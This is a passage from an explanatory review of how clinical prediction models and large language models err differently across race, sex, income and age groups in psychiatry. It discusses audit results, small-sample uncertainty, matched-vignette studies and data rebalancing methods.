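| Came by themselves | 1.7% | 3.3% | 32% |
| Came with the police | 8.3% | 9.4% | 42% |
| Own their home | 2.9% | 3.3% | 29% |
| Supportive housing | 4.3% | 5.0% | 23% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 6.5% | 8.3% | 46% |

The false positive rate was highest in the groups with the most recorded incidents. Even a calibrated model with perfect records would show some of this pattern, because the groups' risks differ. Patients who arrived with the police had more false alarms, but the model also detected a larger share of their incidents (42%). Black patients had more false alarms than white patients, with no sign that the model detected their incidents better.

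Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in false alarms between Black and white patients. Judging from the published rates, the test data contained roughly 1,500 incident-free days for Black patients and more than 6,000 for white patients. The gap also appeared in both sexes, with rates of 5.9% for Black women and 3.5% for white women, and 7.6% for Black men and 4.4% for white men. Middle Eastern men had the highest rate of any combination of race and sex (9.3%), but the rate for Middle Eastern women (3.7%) was close to that for white women.

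These comparisons leave out many patients because the hospital had no record of race for 17% of patients and no record of how 29% arrived.

### Why the incident records may be biased

A patient's aggression enters the data only if staff notice it, consider it serious enough and write it down. Staff may keep a closer watch on a patient who arrived in handcuffs, or interpret one patient's shouting as a threat and another's as distress. As with nurses' ratings, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm if staff prevent the assault.

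Biased records can hide false alarms as well as create them. Suppose a group has 1,000 patient-days with 40 real incidents, and staff also record 30 harmless arguments as incidents. The model learns to predict both, and flags 60 days, of which 20 have a real incident, 20 have an argument and 20 have neither. According to the records, only the last 20 are false alarms, so the false alarm rate is 2.2% (20 of the 930 days without a recorded incident). The true rate is 4.2% (40 of the 960 days without a real incident). If staff in Toronto recorded minor conflicts more readily for Black patients, the true gap in false alarms would be wider than the published one.

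The inputs may also be biased. They include nurses' daily violence ratings, which produce more false alarms for patients who arrive with the police. Racial profiling by police is one way inequity could enter such data, according to the study.

### Suicides that models missed

Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021) published the largest audit of suicide prediction, *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*. They used nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million patients in seven American health systems. They trained two models on half of the patients and tested them on the other half. The table shows what share of the visits followed by suicide within 90 days were in the top 10% for predicted risk.

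| Patients | Visits followed by suicide, per 10,000 | Sensitivity of logistic regression (95% interval) | Sensitivity of random forest (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 2.65 | 62% (59–65%) | 53% (50–56%) |
| Race not recorded | 5.71 | 28% (21–35%) | 29% (23–37%) |
| Black | 0.56 | 10% (0–23%) | 7% (0–17%) |

Very few Black patients in the study died by suicide. The 768 suicides followed 3,143 visits, about four per death, so the 65 such visits by Black patients probably belong to about 16 people, only about half of whom were in the test data. Even so, the whole interval for Black patients is far below the one for white patients.

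A low recorded suicide rate can reduce sensitivity, but it can't fully explain the low sensitivity here. The recorded rate after Hispanic patients' visits was less than half the rate for white patients, yet both models worked well for Hispanic patients. The logistic regression also had an AUC of 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, compared with 0.83 for white patients. AUC does not depend on a cutoff, so the lower value for American Indian and Alaska Native patients means the model was poor at ranking risk within this group.

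Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), from the institute where Coley works, suggests three reasons. Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients have more trouble getting mental health care, so their records contain less information about risk. Clinicians are less likely to diagnose and treat those who do get care. Officials may also record some suicides in these groups as accidents. This label bias would distort both the model and the audit.

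Patients whose race was not recorded had the highest suicide rate of any group, and the models missed about 70% of their visits that preceded a suicide. An auditor who dropped patients with missing race data would not find this.

### Moving a model to another clinic

A model can also fail when clinicians use it on patients unlike those it was trained on. Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, tested this with 755,322 outpatient visits in a Massachusetts health system, of which 1,141 were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. They first tested published models that a research network had developed on millions of visits elsewhere. For mental health visits, the published model had an AUC of 0.65 and found 3% of attempts. A model of the same type, trained on local data with extra weight on the rare attempts,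 had an AUC of 0.92 and found 88%.

They then moved models between primary care and mental health clinics within the same system. One type of model had an AUC of 0.98 when trained and tested on mental health visits, and 0.81 when trained on primary care visits. Its sensitivity fell from 70% to 2%. An AUC of 0.81 is still fairly good, so much of the problem was a cutoff that suited only one of the settings. The results within a single setting may be too favorable, because the researchers appear to have divided the data by visit, which could put the same patient in both the training and the test data.

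Josselyn and colleagues compared groups by dividing one group's rate by another's, and treated ratios below 0.8 as unfair. Most ratios for race, ethnicity and sex were below 0.8. The main exception was a model trained in primary care and tested in mental health clinics, where the ratio of flagging rates between racial groups was 0.97. But this model flagged about 15% of visits and only about 1% of those flags were correct, so the rates were similar partly because the model barely distinguished patients at risk from others.

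In some of the tests, the models identified none of the Black patients who attempted suicide. The paper describes this as unfair treatment of Black patients, but it also reports that the primary care test data contained only one Black patient with an attempt, and the mental health care data contained twelve.

### How many cases an audit needs

Sensitivity is a proportion, and its uncertainty depends on the number of people with the condition, not on the size of the whole dataset. If *p* is the sensitivity and *n* the number of people with the condition, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

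margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

| People with the condition | Margin when sensitivity is 50% |
|---:|---:|
| 12 | ±28 points |
| 20 | ±22 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

The formula fails when a model detects no attempts, but an exact calculation still works. If a model misses the only Black patient with an attempt, its true sensitivity for Black patients could be anything from 0% to 98%. The most sensitive model in primary care missed 56% of all attempts, so a single miss would not be surprising. Twelve patients can reveal only a very large gap. If a model that finds 91% of attempts overall found 6 of 12 among Black patients, the interval would run from 21% to 79%, entirely below 91%, which would suggest a real problem.

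An auditor needs about 97 people with the condition in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 60% and one of 40%. Suicide attempts followed 0.15% of the visits in Massachusetts. At that rate, an auditor would need about 65,000 visits by Black patients to find 97 attempts, but the test data had 9,803.

Some of the Toronto results also rest on very few incidents. The model caught 100% of incidents among South Asian women and 0% among Latin American women, but the published rates imply that each group had only one incident in the test data. For Middle Eastern patients, the sensitivity of 38% seems to be based on about 18 incidents, with a margin of error of 22 points. Their false positive rate is much more certain because it is calculated from days without incidents, which were nearly all days.

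An auditor who compares many groups will also find some gaps by chance. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Researchers can get enough cases by studying a health service where most patients belong to the group. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* did this with 16,835 patients, 85% of them American Indian, of whom 324 had attempted suicide. That many cases would give a margin of error of about 5 points. One of the existing models it tested had been validated on data with no reported American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

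### Children in social care in Wales

In *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, Crowley, Parkin and colleagues (2025) linked health, education and social care records for 26,820 Welsh children aged 10 to 17. They wanted to help social workers decide which children to refer to mental health services. Their best model had an AUC of 0.75, but it identified none of the Black children in the test data who had a mental health problem.

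About 90% of the children were white, and Crowley and colleagues warn that the numbers for many ethnic groups were too small to interpret. The model also had low sensitivity for every group. About a fifth of the children had a recorded problem, and the software couldn't give them more weight when training this type of model. A model that finds 20% of children with a problem, whatever their ethnicity, still has an 11% chance of missing all ten such children in a group. A simpler logistic regression, in which each child with a problem counted about four times as much as a child without one, had more balanced results. Both models were still worse at finding problems in girls and in Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity children.

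The sex difference has a partly innocent explanation. Services had recorded problems in 21.3% of boys and 18.4% of girls, so the models gave boys a somewhat higher risk. They identified a larger share of the boys with problems and correctly ruled out problems in a larger share of the girls without them.

The recorded rates may also be wrong. A child counted as having a problem after a doctor's diagnosis, treatment by child mental health services or a place on their waiting list, so a child whom nobody had referred counted as healthy. This may explain why children with no record of dental checks or immunizations had a lower predicted risk, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that chance or quirks of the data could be responsible, but children who miss the dentist may also miss the appointments at which someone would have noticed their distress.

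### Errors in speech models

*Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* (Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari, 2024) tested models that use the sound of a voice but not the words. In one study, 30 native English speakers gave 229 recorded talks and rated their own anxiety. A linear regression estimated their anxiety from pitch, loudness and two measures of unsteadiness in the voice.

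| Speakers | Average anxiety they reported | Average anxiety the model estimated |
|---|---:|---:|
| African American women | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| African American men | 44.3 | 51.3 |
| White women | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| White men | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| Hispanic women | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| Hispanic men | 56.8 | 51.8 |

The model overestimated anxiety in African American speakers by 7 to 8 points and underestimated it in Hispanic speakers by 3 to 5. But it gave everyone nearly the same score. A model that learns little from the voice does best by predicting scores close to the overall average, so its errors are largest for the groups furthest from that average. White speakers made up half of the sample and scored near the middle of the range, so the estimates for them look accurate.

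Only six speakers were African American. The statistical tests treated each recording as a separate observation, but several recordings of one nervous person provide little evidence about anyone else, so the differences between groups are less certain than the published p-values suggest.

The other study used interviews with 63 men and 44 women. Questionnaire scores indicated depression in 14 of the men and 17 of the women. With 88 voice features, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for depressed and non-depressed people) was 53% for women and 50% for men, and chance would give 50%. The model identified depression in one of the 17 women and one of the 14 men. When Yang and colleagues kept only the features most closely related to depression, the model worked better for men when it used 20 or 60 features and better for women when it used 30, so the gap is probably noise.

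In the same study, 11 of the 20 features that best distinguished depressed from non-depressed speakers also differed significantly between women and men, including the five best. Four of those five were measures of pitch. A model that treats a certain pitch as a sign of depression could therefore partly be detecting the speaker's sex.

The performance of speech models may vary more with age than with sex. *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue* compared groups using a ratio where 1 means the system works equally well for all of them. Averaged over the conditions it screened for, the ratio was 0.86 for sex and 0.33 for age. The results for age were poor for most scales but fairly good for physical fatigue.

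### Phone data and income

Early studies predicted depression from phone data quite well, but in small groups of similar people. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites research in which predictions from location data were much worse in a large, mixed sample than in a smaller sample of students. *PULSE* (2026) describes a test of 18 algorithms on four datasets. Many results were near chance when researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another.

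In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) followed 650 Americans for 16 weeks. From each two weeks of data on location, screen use and estimated sleep, they predicted whether a person would score 10 or more on the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. The best model had an AUC of 0.55. Its AUC was 0.46 for people from families earning less than $20,000 a year and 0.50 for Black participants, so it did no better than chance within these groups.

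They also compared depressed people with healthy people from other groups. The model should give the depressed person the higher risk, but it did so only 45% of the time when that person came from a family earning $100,000 or more and the healthy person came from another income group. It did so 38% of the time when the healthy person was unemployed and the depressed person was not. The model had learned to rank poorer and unemployed people as higher risks whether or not they were depressed. It never received their income or job status, so it must have learned this from how they moved and used their phones.

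Some behaviors were also linked to lower odds of depression in one income group and higher odds in another. One was location entropy, which is high when people divide their time evenly among many places. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 29% lower odds of depression in families earning $60,000 to $99,999, but 42% higher odds in families earning less than $20,000. Regular daily movement showed the same reversal. The model treated both measures as signs of good health, which was wrong for the poorest group.

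Adler and colleagues suggest that poorer people may travel for stressful reasons, such as dealing with benefit offices. They collected the data between 2019 and 2021, a period that included the pandemic, when many low-paid workers also had to leave home and risk infection. If that is the main cause, the reversal may have weakened since. The results also differed by age. More morning phone use went with less depression among people aged 18 to 25 and more among those aged 65 to 74, although the older group had only 22 people.

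The published intervals come from 100 different splits of the same 650 people into training and test sets. They reflect how much the results vary with the split, but not how much they would vary with new participants, so the true uncertainty is larger. The reversals are more convincing than any single group's AUC because they appeared for several measures of movement and several kinds of disadvantage, including disability and lack of health insurance.

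In *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022) predicted mental health from the call logs of 34 men and 21 women. Accuracy differed between the sexes by 15.85 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.001. But the team ran each model 100 times on the same 55 people and seems to have calculated the p-value as if each run were new evidence. With samples this small, the margin of error for the difference is about 22 points, so there may be no gap.

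### Which results agree

The ward model flagged Black patients too often, and the suicide models flagged them too rarely. In both cases, the models followed the recorded rates, which were about twice as high as white patients' for aggression and about a fifth as high for suicide. Staff may record Black patients' aggression more readily, and coroners may record some of their suicides as accidents. Such biases would make the models' errors worse than they appear, but none of these studies checked the records against an independent source. *Comparing random forest and elastic net models to predict substance use disorder* also found more false alarms for Black participants, in models of who would develop a disorder after using cannabis. The same models flagged Asian participants too rarely, though that group was small.

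The results on sex are less consistent. The Welsh models missed more girls, and the Toronto model raised more false alarms about men. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, where 92% of the patients were men, a model that used only administrative data had an AUC of 0.57 for men and 0.49 for women. Adding information about patients' social circumstances raised both AUCs by about 0.03, so most of the gap remained. But Choi and Cohen found that maltreatment scores predicted mental health problems about equally well in boys and girls.

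Some audits by race found no gap. Kaiser Permanente reports that its Washington branch audited the model it uses, which predicts suicide attempts instead of deaths, and found no racial or ethnic disparities. Attempts are more common than deaths, so the model has more cases to learn from, which may partly explain the better result. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients*, which studied people with post-traumatic stress disorder who had received opioids, found similar error rates and calibration for Black and white patients in two periods. Findings of no gap need as much scrutiny as reported gaps, because an audit with 20 cases in a group could easily miss a difference of 20 points.

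Other developers have not yet checked whether their models err more for some groups. Dolatabadi (2026) presents an early-warning system for psychiatric wards that outperformed existing clinical tools, but leaves its effects on equity to future work.

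## Do large language models repeat psychiatry's biases?

Large language models often change a psychiatric diagnosis or recommendation when researchers change only the patient's race, sex or income. The changes don't reliably match clinicians' biases, and some go in the opposite direction. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. Three 2026 papers include newer models, but none compared patients from different groups.

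### How a model can learn a stereotype from text

A large language model learns to predict the next word in huge collections of text, so it learns which words tend to occur together. If news reports and medical articles mention drug abuse more often near "Black" than near "white", the model's predictions will reflect that pattern, whether or not it is true of patients. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which can weaken such associations or add the raters' own. Clinical notes are another possible source of biased associations. Valentine and colleagues found that Black men whose emergency notes were unusually negative had the highest odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis. If a model were trained on those notes, race, criticism and diagnosis would occur together in its training data.

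Straw and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, looked for such associations in word embeddings, which are sets of word vectors like those used to score coherence. One of the two sets they tested was Word2Vec, which Google had trained on about 100 billion words of news. They used it to solve analogies by arithmetic. To complete "white is to depression as Black is to ...", the program calculates

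depression − white + Black

and returns the term whose vector is closest to the result. The answer was "undergone electroshock therapy". When they replaced white and Black with British and Irish, it was "alcoholism".

Straw and Callison-Burch also looked up the psychiatric term closest to each group's name. This method always returns a term, even when none is close. For "African American" it was schizoaffective disorder, which resembles the pattern in clinicians' diagnoses, but the similarity was only 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match. "English" was also closest to schizoaffective disorder, at 0.13, and "Black" was closest to bipolar disorder. The researchers ran no significance tests, so their results show that embeddings link groups with diagnoses but are weak evidence for any particular link.

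*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) looked for associations inside language models using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that each respond to a recognizable theme. In Google's Gemma 2 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients also responded to passages about cocaine abuse and jail. Some of those passages may have come from notes that had already mentioned the patient's race, which could explain part of the overlap. An internal association also may not affect the diagnosis, so researchers need to test the model's answers as well.

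### How a matched-vignette test isolates one word

A matched-vignette test is a vignette experiment with a model in place of the clinicians. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used eight otherwise identical versions of each case, covering four races and both sexes. One condition stated the patient's race and sex, and another suggested them only through the patient's name. The second condition is closer to an ordinary conversation, though a name can also suggest age or class.

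If the answers differ by more than the model's random variation, the changed words must be the cause. The difference is not necessarily an error, because models, like clinicians, can sometimes make fewer mistakes by considering how common a disorder is in each group. The test measures whether a model responds to a patient's group, but to call that response assessment bias, researchers also need to know that it makes the answers less accurate for some patients.

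### The eating disorder study

In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test of psychiatric diagnosis described here. They combined two sexes, four racial or ethnic groups, three age groups, two income levels, two levels of English proficiency and two types of location into 192 patient descriptions. They paired each description with a clear and an ambiguous case of anorexia, each written in three styles, for a total of 1,152 vignettes. They asked ten model configurations to name a single diagnosis per vignette without explaining it.

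In the clear cases, the patient had lost a lot of weight, counted every calorie and feared gaining weight despite medical warnings. The models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases they did so only 24% of the time, and the patient's group made a large difference. (The study uses "Latine" as a gender-neutral form of "Latino".)

| Patients in ambiguous cases | Anorexia | Depression | Depression, men (estimate) | Depression, women (estimate) |
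|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Black | 16% | 62% | 35% | 90% |
| Latine | 7% | 71% | 90% | 50% |
| Asian | 46% | 15% (estimate) | 15% | 15% |

After adjustment for the other characteristics, the odds of a depression diagnosis were 6.09 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95% interval 5.13 to 7.24) and 9.57 times as high for Latine patients (8.00 to 11.45). Black patients had higher odds than white patients in all ten configurations, with odds ratios from 2.7 to 11.7. Low-income patients were also somewhat more likely than high-income patients to be diagnosed with depression and less likely to be diagnosed with anorexia.

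The estimates in the table are rough and follow from the study's published totals and odds ratios, except for the zero for white women, which the study reports directly. In 720 answers, no model diagnosed a white woman with depression. Black men had 0.48 times the odds of a depression diagnosis that white men had, so the higher overall odds for Black patients come entirely from women.

This pattern is suspicious. One model diagnosed depression in 62% of all ambiguous cases but never in a white woman, while it diagnosed depression in about half of the white men with supposedly identical symptoms. It would be remarkable if a few demographic words had such an absolute effect on ten models from five developers. A mistake in the script that joined the patient descriptions to the clinical texts could produce the same result. McCalla and colleagues report that the texts were identical and treat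 the zeros as a statistical complication. They put all the vignettes online, so other researchers can check for such a mistake.

The narrow confidence intervals also make the result look more certain than it is. They reflect thousands of answers, but the ambiguous cases all describe essentially one clinical picture in three styles. A patient with a different mix of symptoms might give quite different ratios.

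### Why ambiguous cases are hard to interpret

The ambiguous cases have no single right answer. In one published example, the patient loses weight and appetite after a stressful event, withdraws from other people and denies being preoccupied with food or weight. The DSM criteria for anorexia include a fear of gaining weight, or behavior that prevents it, and a disturbed view of one's body. Depression may well be the better diagnosis for this patient. If it is, the models were right more often for Black and Latine patients than for white patients, and they misdiagnosed white women.

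The study's settings probably also magnified the differences. McCalla and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model strongly favor its most likely answer. When a model chooses between two diagnoses in one step, this setting raises the odds between them to the tenth power. Suppose the word "Black" made depression only slightly more likely in the model's probabilities, with an odds ratio of 1.2. The odds ratio in its recorded answers would then be about 6.2. A clinician who asked the same model for a list of possible diagnoses might see almost the same list for both patients, but intake software that has to record one diagnosis would show the full difference.

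These models diagnosed a mood disorder more often in Black patients, whereas the best-known bias among American clinicians is to diagnose schizophrenia too often in Black patients. Those clinicians also appear to overlook mood disorders in Black patients. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the vignettes included no hallucinations or delusions, so schizophrenia was never a likely answer.

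All the named models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, and two models each from Mistral and DeepSeek. McCalla and colleagues tested most of them in October 2025 and the Claude models in February 2026. They deliberately chose widely used and cheaper models, but also left out Google's Gemini and the GPT-5 family, which was already available. Anthropic has since retired the two Claude versions.

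### Treatment advice and referrals

A language model's treatment advice can change when a case indicates that the patient is African American, even if the diagnosis stays the same. In 2025, Bouguettaya and colleagues gave four models ten psychiatric cases in which the patient's race was unstated, implied or stated as African American. The diagnoses changed little, but the treatment plans were often worse when race was implied or stated. For example, two models left out medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when the case said the patient was African American. No case described the patient as white, so the study can't show whether that would also have changed the advice. Ten cases are also too few to estimate how often a patient's race affects the treatment a model recommends.

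Other studies have tested how readily models recommend a mental health assessment to patients who sought care for something else. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a 2025 study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions. The models directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. That ratio could mean 7% of patients rather than 1%, or 70% rather than 10%, which would have very different consequences.

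The differences were smaller in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, which collected 136,000 answers from ten models about patients with digestive problems. The models' odds of recommending a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for patients in a control version of the case, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If the models recommended an assessment for 20% of control patients, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean they recommended one for 27% of the comparison group.

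Whether these extra referrals are mistakes depends on the patient. Homeless people have high rates of mental illness, so a doctor might reasonably ask them about it even when they come in with stomach pain. The referral is harmful if it replaces a physical examination, or if the doctor starts to attribute the pain to the patient's state of mind. Counting recommendations doesn't show whether a referral added a useful question or led a doctor to miss bowel disease.

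Some tests have found no significant racial difference. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, includes one by Ito and others in which GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between racial and ethnic groups. That result fits the clear anorexia cases, where the patient's group made almost no difference because the symptoms left little doubt about the diagnosis.

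### When a minority label raises accuracy

Questions with a known answer avoid ambiguity, because researchers can see whether a demographic word makes a model more or less accurate. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) introduced MENTAT, a set of 203 such questions about everyday psychiatric decisions. Clinicians wrote the questions without help from language models, and the researchers inserted different ages, sexes and ethnicities that should not affect the answer. The table shows the average accuracy of 21 models on two types of question. Monitoring questions are about how severe a condition is and how well treatment is working.

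| Patient's label | Diagnosis | Monitoring |
|---|---:|---:|
| African American | 89% | 70% |
| Black | 86% | 78% |
| White | 84% | 75% |
| Asian | 87% | 79% |
| Hispanic | 87% | 63% |
| Native American | 86% | 73% |

The models were least accurate for white patients on diagnosis questions and, by a wide margin, for Hispanic patients on monitoring questions. If the models had simply inherited a tendency to give minority patients less attention, accuracy should have been highest for white patients on both types of question. Accuracy was also 10 points higher for men than for women on monitoring and 8 points higher on triage.

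The labels "Black" and "African American" differ by 8 points on monitoring, more than either differs from "white". They usually describe the same people, so much of what the test measures may be sensitivity to particular words.

The differences may also be less certain than the published margins of 2 to 3 points suggest. When each question carried one randomly chosen ethnicity, the same models averaged 77% on diagnosis, lower than their average for any of the six labels. Ethnicity alone can't explain that. There were only about 45 diagnosis questions, and the average gives some models more weight than others, so accuracy seems to move by several points for reasons unrelated to the patient's group.

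These models are old too. The most advanced from OpenAI and Anthropic were o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024.

### What is known about newer models

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested how irrelevant details affect the risk of hospitalization that language models predict for a patient. They created 50 artificial patients and added up to 50 facts such as eye color, favorite season and whether the person likes chocolate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the newest model), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, and worded the request four ways for each.

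In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and wording, the scores drifted further from the original as the researchers added more facts. This happened with every wording for GPT-4o mini but with only one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper reports that the first five facts caused the largest change, but its method partly guarantees this. It measures each score's distance from the original score. That distance starts at zero, and any random variation makes it positive.

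Some of the "irrelevant" facts in Panda and colleagues' study could act as proxies for race, although the study never changed a patient's race directly. In their explanations, models treated using public transportation as raising a patient's risk and being bilingual as lowering it. Both facts are more common in some income and ethnic groups than in others. The explanations may not reflect how the models arrived at their scores, so they are a reason to test for group differences but don't show that any exist.

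The most recent evidence comes from *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), which asked 41 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, for recommendations in 19 cases. Each request came from a clinician, a relative or the patient. For binge-eating disorder, the models mentioned lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the United States, in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. All the models could name the drug, since each did so at least once in the study.

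The clinician's version always named the diagnosis, while the patient's version usually described only the symptoms, which may explain part of this difference. The patient's version also had misspellings and missing apostrophes. If these errors affected the answers, people with less schooling or people writing in a second language could receive different advice without mentioning their background. Flathers and colleagues left tests of demographic differences for later work.

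### What written cases leave out

A vignette gives the model all the relevant facts at once. In a real interview, a clinician has to draw them out, and bias can affect which questions the clinician asks.

Current models leave questions out of psychiatric interviews. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite before and after they trained it on simulated first interviews. When psychiatrists played the patients, the untrained model ended the interview after a median of 8 turns and the trained one after 60. Other psychiatrists judged the model's list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 33% of interviews before training and 68% after. In a separate set of simulated interviews, the model left out at least one critical question 97% of the time before training and still did so 61% of the time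 after.

The paper doesn't compare its main results between groups of patients. All the interviews were in written English, so accents couldn't affect them. Psychiatrists acting as patients may also describe symptoms more neatly than ill people do, and a patient who distrusts doctors might stop answering long before the sixtieth turn.

Researchers could use software to simulate patients from different groups, which would be much cheaper than hiring psychiatrists. But Schmidgall and colleagues found that simulated patients were only a partial substitute. Tests with them correctly showed that training had improved the model, but the results barely matched psychiatrists' judgments of which cases had improved most (a correlation of 0.09). An audit with simulated patients could therefore rank two models correctly but misidentify the patients each one fails.

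### Is "inherited" the right word?

Some of the models' biases look inherited. Clinicians have long pictured anorexia as an illness of thin, affluent white girls, and the models in the eating disorder study diagnosed it less often in poor, Black and Latine patients. The internal feature that linked Black patients with cocaine and jail is also hard to explain except by the text the models were trained on.

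Other results don't fit this pattern. The same models diagnosed anorexia in 30% of men and 18% of women in the ambiguous cases, although the illness is more common in women and is stereotyped that way. They also diagnosed it most often in Asian patients. McCalla and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings may have overcorrected for stereotypes about women, and that the result for Asian patients may come from cultural stereotypes about thinness. Both explanations are possible, but the study can't test them. Training data could be used to explain a result in either direction, so offering such an explanation doesn't show that the data caused the result.

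Most researchers who discuss the problem look to the data first. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* found that 164 of 201 studies up to 2024 mentioned bias or clinical usefulness, but mostly in connection with data. Comparing a model before and after it is trained on people's ratings would show whether that stage or an earlier one introduced a difference. To test directly for the best-known clinical bias, researchers could give models cases like those of the Cincinnati patients, who had both mood and psychotic symptoms, and check whether the models diagnose schizophrenia more often when the patient is described as a Black man.

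Language models may also inherit bias from other models as developers train them on model-written text. A language model wrote the 48,243 practice cases that Schmidgall and colleagues used for training, along with the correct diagnosis and treatment for each, and clinicians did not review each case. If that model tended to give patients from some groups a particular life story or treatment plan, the new model could learn the same pattern without being trained on any clinician's notes.

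## How far do representative training data reduce the bias?

Representative data reduce the errors a model makes because it has learned from too few people in a group. They don't correct wrong diagnoses in the records, and some models have worked worse for women or minority patients even though these groups made up about half of the data or more. Developers can also rebalance existing data by repeating, weighting or editing records. This often makes a model flag the groups at more similar rates, which is an improvement only if illness is about equally common in the groups.

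### Representative samples and sufficient ones

A sample is representative if it contains each group in the same proportion as the population. Suppose a developer recruits 2,000 people from a city where 5% of residents belong to a minority and 10% of every group have depression. A representative sample includes 100 people from the minority, of whom ten have depression, and 190 people with depression from the majority. The model therefore has to learn what depression looks like in the minority from ten people. If the developer sets aside a fifth of the sample for testing, eight of the ten are left for training, and the other two are too few to measure the model's sensitivity in that group.

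To get 100 minority cases, the developer could recruit 20,000 people in the same proportions as the city, or 1,000 people from each group. The second plan needs a tenth as many people, but its sample no longer has the city's proportions. For any citywide estimate, the developer therefore has to count each minority participant as 0.1 of a person (5% divided by 50%) and each majority participant as 1.9 (95% divided by 50%).

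Including enough people from a group in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will work for them. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* cites a study by Huang and others at a Chicago hospital, where models predicted new mothers' scores on a depression questionnaire. The AUC was lower for Black and Latina women than for white women, although most of the patients were Black or Latina. Training on Black users' Facebook posts also did not make depression easier to detect in Black users.

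### Who is in the datasets

For many models, nobody outside the research team can tell whether the data were representative. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* examines what 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024 reported about the people in their data.

| Information reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of participants | 79 | 39% |
| Any demographic information | 43 | 21% |
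| Age | 35 | 17% |
| Sex or gender | 32 | 16% |
| Race, ethnicity or cultural background | 11 | 5% |
| Education | 9 | 4% |

More of the studies acknowledged the problem than reported the information needed to check it. Fifty-two discussed whether their participants matched the population they were meant to represent, but only five mentioned fairness between groups.

The details are probably missing mainly because two-thirds of the studies used posts from social media and online forums, which rarely come with demographic information. Only ten used health records, and only two of those combined records from more than one site. English was the language of 153 studies, and about half of these did not report this, as if results in English applied everywhere.

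The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus is a common interview dataset whose participants were American veterans and volunteers who answered online advertisements in California. A model could work equally well for men and women in that dataset and still fail for people elsewhere. The review's search ended in January 2025, so reporting may have improved since.

### Repeating, discarding and weighting records

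Oversampling repeats records from a small group until the group counts for as much as a large one. Using each of the ten minority cases 19 times would give 190 records, but the model would still be learning from ten people and might memorize their quirks. Some methods create artificial cases by blending real ones. For example, an equal blend of a speaker with an average pitch of 180 hertz and one at 220 hertz gives an artificial speaker at 200. Such blends always fall between people already in the sample, so they can't represent a form of depression that none of the ten had. Undersampling instead discards records from the larger groups, which wastes data.

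Reweighing keeps every record but changes how much each one counts during training. For each combination of group and label, the developer calculates

weight = expected number / observed number

The table shows an invented dataset of 1,000 new mothers, 11% of whom have a recorded diagnosis of postpartum depression. The expected number is what the data would contain if this label were equally common in every group.

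| Group and label | Observed | Expected | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White, depression | 90 | 600 × 11% = 66 | 0.73 |
| White, no depression | 510 | 600 × 89% = 534 | 1.05 |
| Black, depression | 20 | 400 × 11% = 44 | 2.20 |
| Black, no depression | 380 | 400 × 89% = 356 | 0.94 |

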